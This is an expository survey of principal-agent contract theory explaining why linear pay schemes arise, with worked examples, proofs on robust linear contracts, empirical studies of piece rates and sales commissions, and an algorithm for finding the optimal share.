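The simplified version of the model has become standard because it gives the agent's share of the result, $\alpha$, in a one-line formula. Let the result be $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is effort and the luck term $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Effort costs the agent $ke^2/2$, and he receives $\beta + \alpha x$.

For an agent with exponential utility, a normally distributed payment with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ is worth as much as a sure payment of $\mu - rv/2$. This sure amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The contract's payment has mean $\beta + \alpha e$ and variance $\alpha^2 s^2$, so after his cost the agent is left with

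$$\beta + \alpha e - \frac{k e^2}{2} - \frac{r\alpha^2 s^2}{2}.$$

He sets the marginal cost of effort, $ke$, equal to his share, which gives $e = \alpha/k$. The principal, who is risk neutral, gets $(1-\alpha)e - \beta$. The salary $\beta$ cancels when the two amounts are added, so it only divides the gain. With $e = \alpha/k$, the combined gain is

$$\frac{\alpha}{k} - \frac{\alpha^2}{2k} - \frac{r\alpha^2 s^2}{2}.$$

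Setting its derivative to zero gives $1/k - \alpha/k - r\alpha s^2 = 0$, and hence

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + r k s^2}.$$

The share falls when the agent is more averse to risk or the result is noisier, because the agent then needs more compensation for the risk that each unit of share adds. It also falls when $k$ is higher, because raising the share then adds less effort.

If $r = 2$, $k = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, the share is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ and the agent's effort is 0.5. His effort costs 0.125 and the risk he bears costs another 0.125, so the combined gain is $0.5 - 0.125 - 0.125 = 0.25$. If the principal could observe effort, she would ask for an effort of 1 and pay a fixed wage, and the gain would be $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Moral hazard therefore halves the gain, and in this model the fraction that remains always equals the share.

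With a less noisy result, say $s^2 = 0.1$, the share rises to about 0.83, and with $s^2 = 2$ it falls to 0.2.

If the agent's alternative is worth 0 to him, the best salary in the example happens to be 0, so he earns only a commission of one half. The result has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so it is negative almost a quarter of the time. Because the commission applies to losses too, the agent then owes the principal money, which limited liability would forbid. For a risk-neutral agent, with $r = 0$, the formula gives a share of 1, which amounts to selling him the project.

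### Penalties that beat the linear contract

The simplified model restricts the principal to linear pay. She can do much better in the same one-shot setting if she is free to choose any contract. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, finished in 1975) gives conditions under which the harsh penalties described earlier come close to the ideal.

Suppose the principal in the example pays a fixed wage of 0.66 unless the result falls below −2.54, in which case the agent owes her 6.38. If he chooses an effort of 1, this threshold is five standard deviations below the mean, and the result falls below it about once in 3.5 million tries. If he cuts his effort to 0.9, the chance doubles. The penalty is just severe enough to make an effort of 1 his best choice, and the contract exactly compensates him for the cost of his effort and the risk. The principal keeps 0.34,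 compared with 0.25 under the best linear contract.

If the principal moves the threshold to ten standard deviations below the mean and raises the agent's penalty to about 25, the wage falls to 0.58 and she keeps 0.42. As the threshold drops further and the penalty grows, her gain approaches 0.5.

The trick depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Stole (1993) sketches the proof in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* and states the other condition, that punishments have no limit. Müller (1997) extends the result in *The Mirrlees-Problem Revisited* to several other distributions, including the lognormal, gamma and Weibull.

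Nobody would sign such a contract, because the parties would have to agree on the odds of an event that neither will ever see, and the agent would have to be able to pay. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It matters because it shows that linear pay has no justification in the one-shot model, so the share formula depends entirely on the dynamic theorem.

In the dynamic model the penalty fails because the agent can watch the total. If it is well above −2.54 near the end of the period, he is very unlikely to be penalized, so he stops working. He works only when the total is close to the threshold.

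### Other ways to reach a linear contract

Edmans and Gabaix derive linear pay without exponential utility, normal luck or continuous time. They change the order of events so that the agent learns his luck $\varepsilon$ before he chooses his effort in each period. Suppose that the cost of effort is money, $c(e)$, and that the principal wants the same effort $e^*$ whatever the luck. Once he knows $\varepsilon$, the agent faces no risk in that period and simply maximizes $s(e+\varepsilon) - c(e)$, where $s$ is the pay schedule. He chooses $e^*$ only if

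$$s'(e^* + \varepsilon) = c'(e^*) \quad \text{for every possible } \varepsilon .$$

The right side is a single number, so the schedule must have the same slope everywhere. With a cost of $e^2/2$ and a target effort of 0.5, the slope is 0.5. If the agent chose effort before learning his luck, only the average slope would have to equal 0.5, and many schedules would work.

The result holds for any degree of risk aversion and a wide range of noise distributions. It requires noise that the agent can see and react to, such as the state of demand, rather than an error in measuring his output. If the benefit of money and the burden of effort multiply each other, as Edmans and Gabaix assume for chief executives, the percentage change in pay is linear in the percentage change in the firm's value.

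Stole mentions a simpler reason for linear pay, which applies when a principal has many agents who can trade output among themselves. If sharecroppers earn a higher rate on large harvests, they can put several harvests in one farmer's name and split the extra money. If the rate falls as the harvest grows, they can divide a large harvest among several names, so only a constant rate leaves them nothing to gain from trading.

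Holmström and Milgrom thought that linear rules were popular mainly because they were robust. But they conceded, in a passage that Dütting and Talgam-Cohen quote, that their model did not make this point well.

### Jobs with several tasks

Most employees earn a fixed salary, although the formula suggests that most workers should earn a sizeable share of what they produce. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained this by the variety of tasks in a job. Suppose a salesperson divides his time between selling, which the firm can measure exactly, and looking after its reputation, which it can measure badly or not at all. A commission on sales draws his time away from customers with complaints. If the two tasks compete for the same hours and reputation is essential, the firm has to reward both at the same rate, and the poor measure of reputation keeps that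 rate low. If the firm cannot measure reputation, the best commission on sales is zero.

Holmström's lecture describes the case of Wells Fargo, an American bank that pressed its branches to sell more products to each customer. Some managers met their goals by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. The problem was more in how the bank measured performance than in the shape of the pay scheme, since a constant commission per account would also have rewarded fake accounts.

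### What pay records show about incentives

Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2009), in *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality*, used a long-running survey of American households and found that a growing fraction of jobs paid bonuses, commissions or piece rates. Pay in these jobs was more closely tied to workers' productive characteristics than pay in other jobs. The paper groups these three kinds of pay together, so it doesn't show how common linear pay is.

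Surveys of how firms organize sales fit the multitask explanation. In work from the mid-1980s that Holmström cites, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein compared electronics manufacturers' own sales employees with independent representatives. The independents were paid entirely by commission and could sell other firms' goods, while the employees earned fixed wages and could sell only their employer's. Firms relied more on employees when individual performance was hard to judge and when duties other than selling were important.

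The data fit the share formula's prediction about risk less well. The formula says that noise should lower the agent's share, but Canice Prendergast observed in 2002 that riskier settings often come with stronger incentives. His explanation is that the risk in many jobs concerns what the agent should do, which the agent may know better than the principal. An oil driller in an uncertain field, for example, needs an incentive to use his own knowledge. The formula treats all noise as measurement error, and a researcher who sees only that profits fluctuate cannot tell whether the cause is measurement error or uncertainty about what the agent should do.

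The best-known evidence on piece rates comes from Safelite, a company that replaces car windshields. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a case study by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, its chief executive complained that installers spent about two and a half hours of an eight-hour day putting in glass. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, and Edward Lazear compared output before and after. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, put the gain at 20% to 36% of output, depending on which controls he used. About half of the gain from individual workers went to them as higher wages. The final estimate, published in 2000, was a 44% rise in output per worker. Only about half of that rise came from the same people working harder, and much of the rest came from changes in who worked there, since piece rates are most attractive to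 fast installers.

The Safelite comparison is between a piece rate and an hourly wage, so it shows that marginal pay matters, but not that a constant rate is better than a rising one. Safelite's plan was not strictly linear, because it guaranteed installers a minimum hourly wage, and a slow worker whose piece-rate earnings fell below that floor earned nothing extra for another windshield. Holmström adds that firms that succeed with piece rates tend to change much else at the same time. A worker paid by the windshield has a reason to install it carelessly, and Safelite made installers redo faulty work in their own time.

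### Selling to the calendar

Several studies test whether workers exploit bends in the pay schedule, the behaviour that motivated the 1987 paper. Paul Healy found in 1985 that executives tended to choose accounting entries that lowered reported earnings when earnings were too low for a bonus or already above the bonus cap. This moved profit into a later year, when it could count towards a bonus.

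In a 1998 paper, Paul Oyer looked for the same pattern in firms' sales. Many sales and executive contracts reward annual totals in a non-linear way. Manufacturers' fiscal years end in different months, so he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from that of the season. After accounting for the season, sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year and lower at its beginning. His data covered whole firms, not individual contracts, so he inferred the role of pay from the timing of sales.

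In 2014 Ian Larkin published a study of individual deals at a large software vendor, where a salesperson's commission rate rose steeply with sales during the quarter and reset at the start of the next. A salesperson on track for a high rate had a strong reason to close a deal before the quarter ended, and a discount was the easiest way to persuade the customer. Larkin found much lower prices on deals that closed in quarters when the salesperson had this incentive, and he estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue.

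A constant commission would have removed the reason to move deals between quarters. But Larkin's figure does not measure the profit the vendor would have gained by switching to one, because the steep rates may also have drawn out more effort or attracted better salespeople, and a linear plan would lose any such benefits. Salespeople who can set prices would also still have a reason to give discounts under a constant commission, since they bear only a fraction of the lost revenue.

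Other evidence suggests that bonuses need not lead to much gaming. In 2008 Thomas Steenburgh studied individual orders at a firm that paid lump-sum bonuses for meeting quotas. He concluded that the bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder and did little to shift the timing of orders. The results may differ for software because salespeople who negotiate large contracts have a lot of control over the price and date of a sale.

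### Replacing one contract with another

Two studies estimated models of how salespeople plan their effort and used them to evaluate whole pay plans. Their conclusions about quotas were opposite.

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair worked with an American contact lens manufacturer and published their results in 2011. The company paid a salary and a commission on sales above a quota and below a ceiling, and it tended to raise the quota of anyone who did well. Using three years of records for 87 salespeople, Misra and Nair estimated how each would respond to other plans. In their model, salespeople held back near the ceiling and avoided good quarters that would raise their quotas. On their advice, the company dropped the quota and the ceiling and paid commission on all sales. Revenue rose by 9%, about $12 million a year.

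This is the closest any of these studies comes to a trial of linear pay, and the outcome matched the model's prediction. But the whole sales force switched at once, so there was no group on the old plan to compare with. The reform also ended the practice of raising quotas after good results. Some of the gain may have come from that change, and a bonus plan with fixed quotas might have produced that part of the gain too.

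Doug Chung, Thomas Steenburgh and K. Sudhir (2014) studied a large seller of office equipment that paid salaries, commissions, and quarterly and annual bonuses. They estimated that the bonuses raised productivity in every group of salespeople. Quarterly bonuses helped weak performers most, by keeping them on pace to meet the annual quota. The best performers kept working after meeting their quotas because the company paid an extra commission on sales above quota. The bonuses and the extra commission both make pay non-linear.

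This work estimates the gains from bonuses by comparing the firm's actual plan with simulated ones. The firm never ran a plan without a bonus, so the estimates depend on the model being right about how salespeople would behave under one. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Misra and Nair removed a ceiling, where marginal pay dropped to zero, while the office equipment seller paid more per sale beyond the quota. A linear plan can beat a poor non-linear plan and still lose to a good one, and neither study compares a linear plan with the best non-linear plan for the same sales force.

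### Learning the contract from an experiment

A firm may be able to improve its contract without a full model of its workers. George Georgiadis and Michael Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, ask how much a firm can learn by paying some workers under the current contract and others under a slightly different one. They assume that effort has one dimension and that the firm knows how much its workers value money.

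Let $s(x)$ be the current pay for result $x$, and let $t_0(x)$ be the small change in pay that the principal tests. She records the change $g(x)$ in the probability of each result. Because effort has one dimension, a different small change in pay, $t(x)$, alters the probabilities in the same pattern, only by more or less. The size of its effect relative to the tested one is

$$\frac{\sum_x u'(s(x))\, t(x)\, g(x)}{\sum_x u'(s(x))\, t_0(x)\, g(x)} .$$

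The agent's cost of effort, which the principal cannot see, affects the numerator and the denominator equally and drops out.

Suppose a risk-neutral agent can produce a low, middling or high result, and the principal tests an extra payment of 1 for a high one. The chance of a low result falls by 0.06, while the chances of a middling and a high result rise by 0.02 and 0.04. She can infer, without testing it, that an extra payment of 1 for a middling result would have half the effect, since $0.02/0.04 = 1/2$. If she knows how often each result occurs, she can also calculate the cost of each change and find the most profitable one.

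Georgiadis and Powell checked the method against data from a 2018 experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which thousands of online workers pressed two keys in alternation for ten minutes under a variety of pay schemes. The task involves only one dimension of effort, as the theory requires, and the workers did not have to consider colleagues, customers or the next quarter. In a sales job, the same test would miss any shift from unmeasured work to measured work. It also predicts only the effects of small changes, so a firm can use it to judge whether to adjust its current commission schedule slightly, but not whether a linear contract would be better than every other contract.

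## Linear contracts as the safest choice under uncertainty, 2015 to 2026

Holmström and Milgrom suspected that no traditional model could convincingly explain the popularity of linear pay by its robustness. In a traditional model the principal assigns a probability to everything she does not know, so she can tailor the contract to those probabilities. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops this assumption. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions and thinks there may be others, but she cannot say how likely any of them is. She judges each contract by the least it could earn her, and the best contract by this measure is linear.

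### Actions the principal does not know about

The principal and the agent are risk neutral, and limited liability applies. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, including the cost of each and the probability it gives to each reward. The agent can take any of these actions and may have others that the principal does not know about. An unknown action may have any nonnegative cost and any probabilities over the possible rewards, the lowest of which is 0. A contract's guarantee is the principal's lowest expected payoff over all the sets of actions the agent might have.

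In Carroll's example, the contract pays the agent one third of output, and the principal knows of an action that would net him 400 on average. He can always take that action, so whatever he chooses will net him at least 400, and his average payment is therefore at least 400. The principal keeps two units for every unit she pays, so she gets at least 800 on average, even if he takes an action she doesn't know about.

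For a share $\alpha$, let $U(\alpha)$ be the most the agent can net from the known actions, the largest value of $\alpha R - c$ among them. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit she pays, so her guarantee is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U(\alpha).$$

The principal cannot count on more than this guarantee, because the agent may have a free action that the principal doesn't know about, with an average reward just above $U(\alpha)/\alpha$. The agent would choose that action, leaving the principal with almost exactly the guarantee.

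In the worked example with rewards 0, 1 and 7, shares of 0.25 and 0.5 both earn the principal 3 if the agent has only the three listed actions, but the larger share is much safer if he may have others. At a share of 0.25 the agent takes action 2 and nets nothing, so he would switch to any free action with even a tiny positive average reward, and the principal's guarantee is zero. At a share of 0.5 he nets 1, and the principal is guaranteed at least 1 as well.

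### Why no other contract guarantees more

Non-linear contracts can also offer guarantees. The optimal contract in the worked example pays 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise, and the agent nets 0.5 from the listed actions. Suppose he also has a free action that yields 7 with probability slightly above 1/6 and nothing otherwise. He expects slightly more than 0.5 from it, so he takes it, and the principal expects about $(7-3)/6 = 0.67$.

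Under this contract, the principal pays 3 and keeps 4 when the reward is 7, and she pays nothing for the other rewards, so she always keeps at least 4/3 of what she pays. The agent's average payment is at least 0.5, so the principal's average profit is at least $\tfrac43 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.67$, whatever unknown actions the agent has.

Suppose the principal instead pays 3/7 of every reward. She then keeps 4/3 times as much as she pays, whatever the reward. The new contract pays the same as the old one for rewards of 0 and 7 and more for a reward of 1, so the most the agent can net from the known actions rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The principal's guarantee rises from 0.67 to 0.95.

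The general proof follows the same steps. Carroll found the required relation by drawing a line that touches the graph of pay against reward. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, get it more quickly from linear programming. Take any contract with payments $t_j$, and let $U$ be the most the agent can net from the known actions under it. The worst unknown action is free, and its probabilities minimize the principal's average take, provided that the agent's average payment is at least $U$. This is a linear program, and its dual supplies two numbers, $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\mu$, such that

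$$r_j - t_j \;\ge\; \mu + \lambda t_j \quad \text{for every } j,$$

and the contract's guarantee is exactly $\mu + \lambda U$. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$t_j \;\le\; \frac{r_j - \mu}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the principal pays the amount on the right instead of $t_j$. No payment falls, so the agent's net payoff from the known actions is at least $U$. The inequality now holds with equality, and the principal's guarantee is still at least $\mu + \lambda U$.

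The new contract pays a constant plus a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the reward. The constant is the payment for a reward of 0, which is at least what the old contract paid for that reward, so it is not negative. Removing the constant saves the principal money and leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The remaining contract is linear and guarantees the principal at least as much as the old one.

Other contracts may tie with the best linear one. Carroll rules out ties if every known action, apart from doing nothing, can produce every possible reward.

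The proof uses only one unknown action, so the result also holds if the principal worries about just one. But she must consider any action possible, because the proof would fail if she worried only about actions that resemble the known ones.

### The size of the guarantee

To find the best share, start with a single known action that has expected reward $R$ and cost $c$. The guarantee from a share $\alpha$ is

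$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(\alpha R - c) \;=\; R + c - \left(\alpha R + \frac{c}{\alpha}\right).$$

The bracket is smallest when $\alpha R = c/\alpha$, which gives a share of $\alpha = \sqrt{c/R}$. The bracket then equals $2\sqrt{cR}$, and the guarantee is

$$R + c - 2\sqrt{cR} \;=\; \left(\sqrt R - \sqrt c\right)^2 .$$

With several known actions, the principal computes this amount for each and builds the contract on the largest.

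In the worked example, action 2 gives $(\sqrt4 - \sqrt1)^2 = 1$ and action 3 gives $(\sqrt6-\sqrt2)^2 \approx 1.07$. The safest share is therefore $\sqrt{2/6} \approx 0.58$. If the agent has no other actions, he takes action 3 and the principal keeps 2.54, which is 0.46 less than under the best linear contract for the known actions.

A guarantee of 1.07 is low for a principal who could earn 3 if she knew every action. It has to hold even if the agent has a free action with an average reward of about 2.54, more than half of what he produces in an ordinary week at a cost of 1. Carroll calls this an immediate criticism of the model, since few people can produce that much without effort. He shows that a linear contract is still optimal if the principal also knows the minimum cost of producing any given average reward, as long as this minimum is a convex function of the reward.

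Such knowledge can raise the guarantee greatly. Suppose the principal knows that any action with average reward $R$ costs the agent at least $R^2/18$. Action 3 costs exactly this minimum and action 2 slightly more. The safest share to give the agent is now 2/3. At that share the agent nets 2 from action 3, and no cheaper action could net him as much, so the principal is guaranteed 2.

The result depends on limited liability, because without it the principal would sell the agent the project, as in the basic model. The result also fails if unknown actions can give the agent a large private benefit. For example, if the agent might be able to steal the whole output, the principal has no guarantee. Linear pay remains optimal if the agent requires a minimum expected net payoff to accept the contract, and the principal cannot raise her guarantee by letting him choose from a menu of contracts.

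Carroll does not claim that firms carry out this calculation. He suggests that people who cannot write down or solve their exact problem may settle for a contract that does reasonably well across many approximate versions of it. This plausibly explains why linear pay is common, but it is hard to test because a firm that uses linear pay out of habit would look the same.

### When the principal knows the averages

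Dütting and colleagues' *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* studies a principal who knows the possible rewards and each action's cost and expected reward, but not the probability of each reward under each action. For example, a company may know that an ordinary week brings in 4 on average without knowing whether the 4 comes from many small orders or a few large ones. The paper also measures how much a principal can lose by using linear pay.

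Under a linear contract, the principal earns the same whatever those probabilities are, and so can still count on 3 in the worked example. The contract that pays 3 for a reward of 7 is less safe. Suppose every action yields either 0 or 7, with the averages still 4 for action 2 and 6 for action 3. Action 2 then yields 7 with probability 4/7, and action 3 with probability 6/7. The agent nets 0.71 from action 2 and 0.57 from action 3, so he takes action 2, and the principal's payoff falls from 3.5 to 2.29.

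This change of probabilities also proves the general result. Take any contract, and let $r_m$ be the largest possible reward. Suppose that action $i$ yields $r_m$ with probability $R_i/r_m$ and otherwise yields nothing, so its average reward is still $R_i$. Every action now has the same two possible outcomes, so by the theorem about projects with two outcomes, some linear contract earns the principal at least as much as the original contract. The linear contract earns the same amount under any other probabilities with these averages, while the original may earn less under some of them, so the linear contract's guarantee is at least as high.

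Dütting and colleagues gave a longer proof that uses a third reward and considers two cases, where the payment for that reward lies above or below the line joining the payments for the two extreme rewards. Zuo (2026) pointed out in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that the two extreme rewards are enough.

The theorem assumes that a reward of 0 is possible. If the lowest possible reward is above 0, the safest contract pays a share of the amount by which the reward exceeds that minimum, as in the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 3.

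This guarantee is much higher than Carroll's because the principal knows much more. She has a complete list of actions with exact costs and averages, and the guarantee may not hold if any of these is wrong.

### Jobs with several measures of performance

The argument from two extreme rewards does not extend to a job with several tasks, because mixing a single lowest and a single highest point cannot produce every average of several scores. Zuo's 2026 paper solves this problem for an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own noisy score. The principal knows the average scores that each choice of effort produces, but not the probability of each possible score. The safest contract pays a fixed rate per point on each score.

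An example with one task shows the method. Suppose a salesperson's score lies between 0 and 10 and averages $a$ if he makes an effort of $a$, which costs him $a^2/8$. His employer offers a bonus of 5 for a score of at least 5. For any effort up to 5, his average bonus is at most $a$, and it equals $a$ if the score is always either 0 or 5. In that case he maximizes $a - a^2/8$, so he chooses an effort of 4 and earns an average bonus of 4. A commission of 1 per point also leads him to choose 4 and pays him 4 on average. The employer does equally well with the commission under any other probabilities that give the same average scores, but might do worse with the bonus.

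In general, Zuo finds the highest average pay that the contract could give for each effort under any possible probabilities, and picks the effort at which this pay exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A straight line touches the graph of highest pay at that point, and its slope equals the marginal cost of effort. With several tasks, the line becomes a plane with one slope for each task, which is that task's commission rate. This plane describes a contract that, under at least one set of probabilities, induces the same effort as the original contract for the same average pay. As in the earlier proofs, removing the constant then leaves a linear contract.

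The principal can lose a substantial share of welfare by choosing a linear contract for its safety. If doubling every effort multiplies the agent's cost by $2^k$, a linear contract pays him exactly $k$ times his cost. With quadratic costs, the principal pays the agent double his cost. If her benefit also grows in proportion to the square root of effort, she keeps about 79% of the maximum possible welfare.

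### Drawing the share at random

Carroll assumed that the principal offers a single fixed contract, and he left open whether she could do better by choosing one at random. In 2023 Ashwin Kambhampati proved that she can, by randomizing between two linear contracts. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, then found the best way to randomize. Kambhampati, Juuso Toikka and Rakesh Vohra found it independently, and the two groups merged their work into the 2025 paper on randomization.

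In the lottery, the principal draws a share, and the agent sees it before he acts. The unknown actions are the same whatever she draws. At a fixed share of 0.58, the worst unknown action for her is a zero-cost one with an average reward of about 2.54. If the agent had that action, he would also take it at a share of 0.2, and the principal would then keep 80% of the reward. She gains by mixing low and high shares because the low ones protect her against low-cost actions and the high ones let her benefit from costly actions.

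The best lottery draws shares between 0 and some limit $\alpha^*$, with a density proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$. Let $e(\alpha)$ be the average reward of the action the agent takes at share $\alpha$. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)e(\alpha)$, and the factor $1-\alpha$ cancels with the density, so her average payoff is

$$\frac{1}{-\ln(1-\alpha^*)}\int_0^{\alpha^*} e(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Raising the share by a small amount $d\alpha$ raises the agent's net payoff by $e(\alpha)\,d\alpha$. His net payoff is zero at a share of 0, so the integral equals his net payoff at $\alpha^*$. This is at least $U(\alpha^*)$, which he could get from the known actions, whatever unknown actions he also has. The principal's guarantee is therefore $U(\alpha^*)/(-\ln(1-\alpha^*))$, and she chooses $\alpha^*$ to maximize it. Peng and Tang also construct a set of actions against which no contract earns more than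 this maximum.

In the worked example, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.70, half of the shares drawn are below 0.45, and the guarantee is about 1.83. The table compares the contracts.

| Contract | Payoff if the agent has only the three listed actions | Guarantee if he may have others |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 for a reward of 7 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share of 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 1.07 |
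| Random share up to 0.70 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The lottery has a much higher guarantee than the best fixed share. But it earns less if there are no unknown actions, because the agent does nothing whenever the share it draws is below 0.25. A principal who thought unknown actions were unlikely would not want the lottery.

Suppose the only known action apart from doing nothing has an expected reward of 1 and a cost of 0.9. The best fixed share guarantees the principal about 0.0026, while the best lottery over shares guarantees about 0.02, nearly eight times as much. This ratio grows without bound as the cost approaches the reward.

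This challenge weakens the case for linear pay less than the case for a fixed share. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the principal can replace each contract in any lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one and do at least as well. Every agent still receives a plain commission, but the rate may differ between agents.

Randomizing the agent's share helps only if the draw does not affect which actions he has. This is reasonable if his skills and tools are already in place when he learns his share. If he looks for new shortcuts after learning it, the principal has to consider the worst case separately for each draw. Randomizing then gains her nothing, and Carroll's fixed share is optimal again.

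### Learning from earlier agents

A principal who hires a new agent in each period may learn what agents can do. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (updated November 2026), Liu (2022) assumes that she sees each agent's action before writing the next contract. This is a strong assumption, because she learns the action's cost and outcome probabilities, which moral hazard normally hides. The best contracts depend on how one agent's possible actions relate to the next agent's.

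If they are unrelated, the principal learns nothing useful and offers Carroll's contract every time.

If the set of actions can grow but never shrink, an action that one agent takes remains available to all later ones. Linear contracts are then optimal in every period, whatever happened before. With two periods and one known action, the principal sets the first share higher than Carroll's formula recommends. If the agent has a valuable unknown action, a higher share gives him more reason to use it, and the principal can then rely on it in the second period. The increase is largest when the two periods matter equally to her, and it disappears as she becomes very patient.

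If every agent has the same set of actions, the principal also learns that the first agent had no action that would have paid him more under his contract. She can therefore offer the same contract again without fearing that the next agent will choose a hidden action instead. Repeating the contract is worth more to her if it leaves her a large part of the output, so she sets the first agent's share below Carroll's. A non-linear contract can be best in a later period only if she used one earlier, so she never needs one if she starts with the best linear contract.

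Linear pay is not the safest choice under every kind of partial knowledge. In models by Justin Burkett and Maxwell Rosenthal, and by Nemanja Antic and George Georgiadis, the principal has no list of known actions and knows only how the agent responded to a few past contracts. A 2021 paper by Antic instead sets a minimum for how productive an unknown action can be. Kambhampati and colleagues list all three among the models in which the safest fixed contract is not linear.

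### Shares for a team

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends Carroll's approach to several agents whose hidden actions together determine one result. The agents know all the actions available to each of them, but the principal knows only some. The safest contracts align the agents' interests, so that they all gain from the same results. If the team must divide the whole result among its members, the safest contract gives each member a fixed share, as equity does. Fixed shares are also safest for an outside principal who keeps what is left.

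The guarantee comes from an argument like the one for a single agent. A member with share $\alpha_i$ and cost $c_i$ nets $\alpha_i R - c_i$. Dividing this by $\alpha_i$ does not change his ranking of his own actions, so he acts as if to maximize $R - c_i/\alpha_i$. When he changes his action, this amount changes by exactly as much as

$$P = R - \sum_j \frac{c_j}{\alpha_j},$$

because the other members' costs stay the same. If the team's actions make $P$ as large as possible, no member can gain by changing his own, so the team is in equilibrium. Unknown actions can only raise the maximum of $P$, and $R$ is never less than $P$. The principal can therefore count on a fraction $1 - \sum_i \alpha_i$ of the highest $P$ that the known actions allow, provided that the team settles on the equilibrium she prefers.

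The best share for each member is $\sqrt{c_i/R}$, the same formula as for a single agent. For the best set of known actions, the guarantee is $\left(\sqrt R - \sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$, which Peng and Tang quote from Dai and Toikka.

This guarantee shrinks quickly as the team grows. Suppose a job has an expected reward of 6 and a total cost of 2. If one agent does it alone, the principal's guarantee is 1.07. If two agents split the cost equally, each needs a share of 0.41, and the guarantee falls to 0.20. With three agents it falls to zero, although the reward and the total cost are the same. Each agent bears the full cost of his own effort but receives only a fraction of what it produces, so he is tempted to free ride, leaving the work to the others. Dai and Toikka show that the principal has a positive guarantee if and only if the known actions are productive enough.

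In Zuo's team model, the agents are also uncertain. They know the average result of their joint effort but not how likely each result is, and they will work only if doing so is an equilibrium whatever those probabilities are. When the team produces nothing on average unless every member works, and the result is uncertain even if they all do, a single member's non-linear contract makes nobody working the only equilibrium. A contract that pays a constant plus a share of the result does not cause this problem.

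Robustness can even justify basing one agent's pay on the results of another who works separately. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, studies a principal who sees each agent's result but does not know all the actions available to them. One agent's result reveals nothing about another's effort, so under the informativeness principle it should not affect the other's pay. Kambhampati shows that the safest contract must nevertheless make pay depend on other agents' results. When the agents are alike and each can only succeed or fail, each one's pay rises with the other's performance.

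## Finding the best share for one agent, 2016 to 2025

A principal who pays her agent a share of the reward can find the best share without trying every number between 0 and 1, because the agent's choices change in a regular way as the share rises.

### One line for each action

The agent's net payoff from an action, $\alpha R - c$, plotted against the share $\alpha$, is a straight line that starts at $-c$ with slope $R$. The agent's best response at any share is the action with the highest line. Dütting and colleagues base their analysis of linear contracts in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* on this graph, and they call the curve formed by the highest line at each share the upper envelope.

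In the worked example, the lines are $0$, $4\alpha - 1$ and $6\alpha - 2$. The flat line is highest until $\alpha = 1/4$, and the line for action 2 is highest from there until $\alpha = 1/2$, where actions 2 and 3 both give the agent a net payoff of 1. Above that share, action 3 is best. The shares at which the best response changes, here $1/4$ and $1/2$, are the critical values.

The actions always come up in the same order. Suppose the agent takes action $i$ at share $\alpha$ and action $k$ at a larger share $\alpha'$. Then

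$$\alpha R_i - c_i \ge \alpha R_k - c_k \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha' R_k - c_k \ge \alpha' R_i - c_i .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\alpha'-\alpha)(R_k - R_i) \ge 0$, so the expected reward is at least as high at the larger share. The left inequality then gives $c_k \ge c_i$, and the right one bounds the extra cost by $\alpha'(R_k - R_i)$. Since $\alpha' \le 1$, the extra cost is at most the extra reward, so welfare does not fall either. As the share rises, the agent therefore moves through actions in order of increasing reward, cost and welfare, and he never returns to an earlier one. With $n$ actions, he can switch at most $n-1$ times.

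### Why only critical values can be best

Between two critical values the agent keeps taking the same action, so raising the share only lowers the principal's payoff, $(1-\alpha)R$. In the example, her payoff drops from 3 to 2 as the share rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while the agent takes the same action.

At a share of 1/2, the principal's payoff jumps back up to 3. The agent is indifferent between actions 2 and 3 at that share, so the whole increase in welfare, from 3 to 4, goes to the principal. The same is true at every critical value. The principal pays least for an action by offering the smallest share at which the agent will take it, so the best share is either a critical value or zero.

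### The algorithm

The principal can now find the best share in a few steps.

1. Compute each action's expected reward and sort the actions by it. Start the list with the free action that has the highest reward, and ignore any action with a lower one.
2. Go through the list and drop every action whose line is never on top.
3. For each remaining action after the first, compute the critical value at which the agent switches to it from the one before, $\alpha_i = \dfrac{c_i - c_{i-1}}{R_i - R_{i-1}}$, and ignore any above 1.
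4. Compare the payoffs $(1-\alpha_i)R_i$ with the payoff from a share of zero, and take the largest.

In the worked example, the critical values are $(1-0)/(4-0) = 1/4$ and $(2-1)/(6-4) = 1/2$. The principal's payoffs at these shares are $\tfrac34 \cdot 4 = 3$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 3$, compared with 0 at a share of zero.

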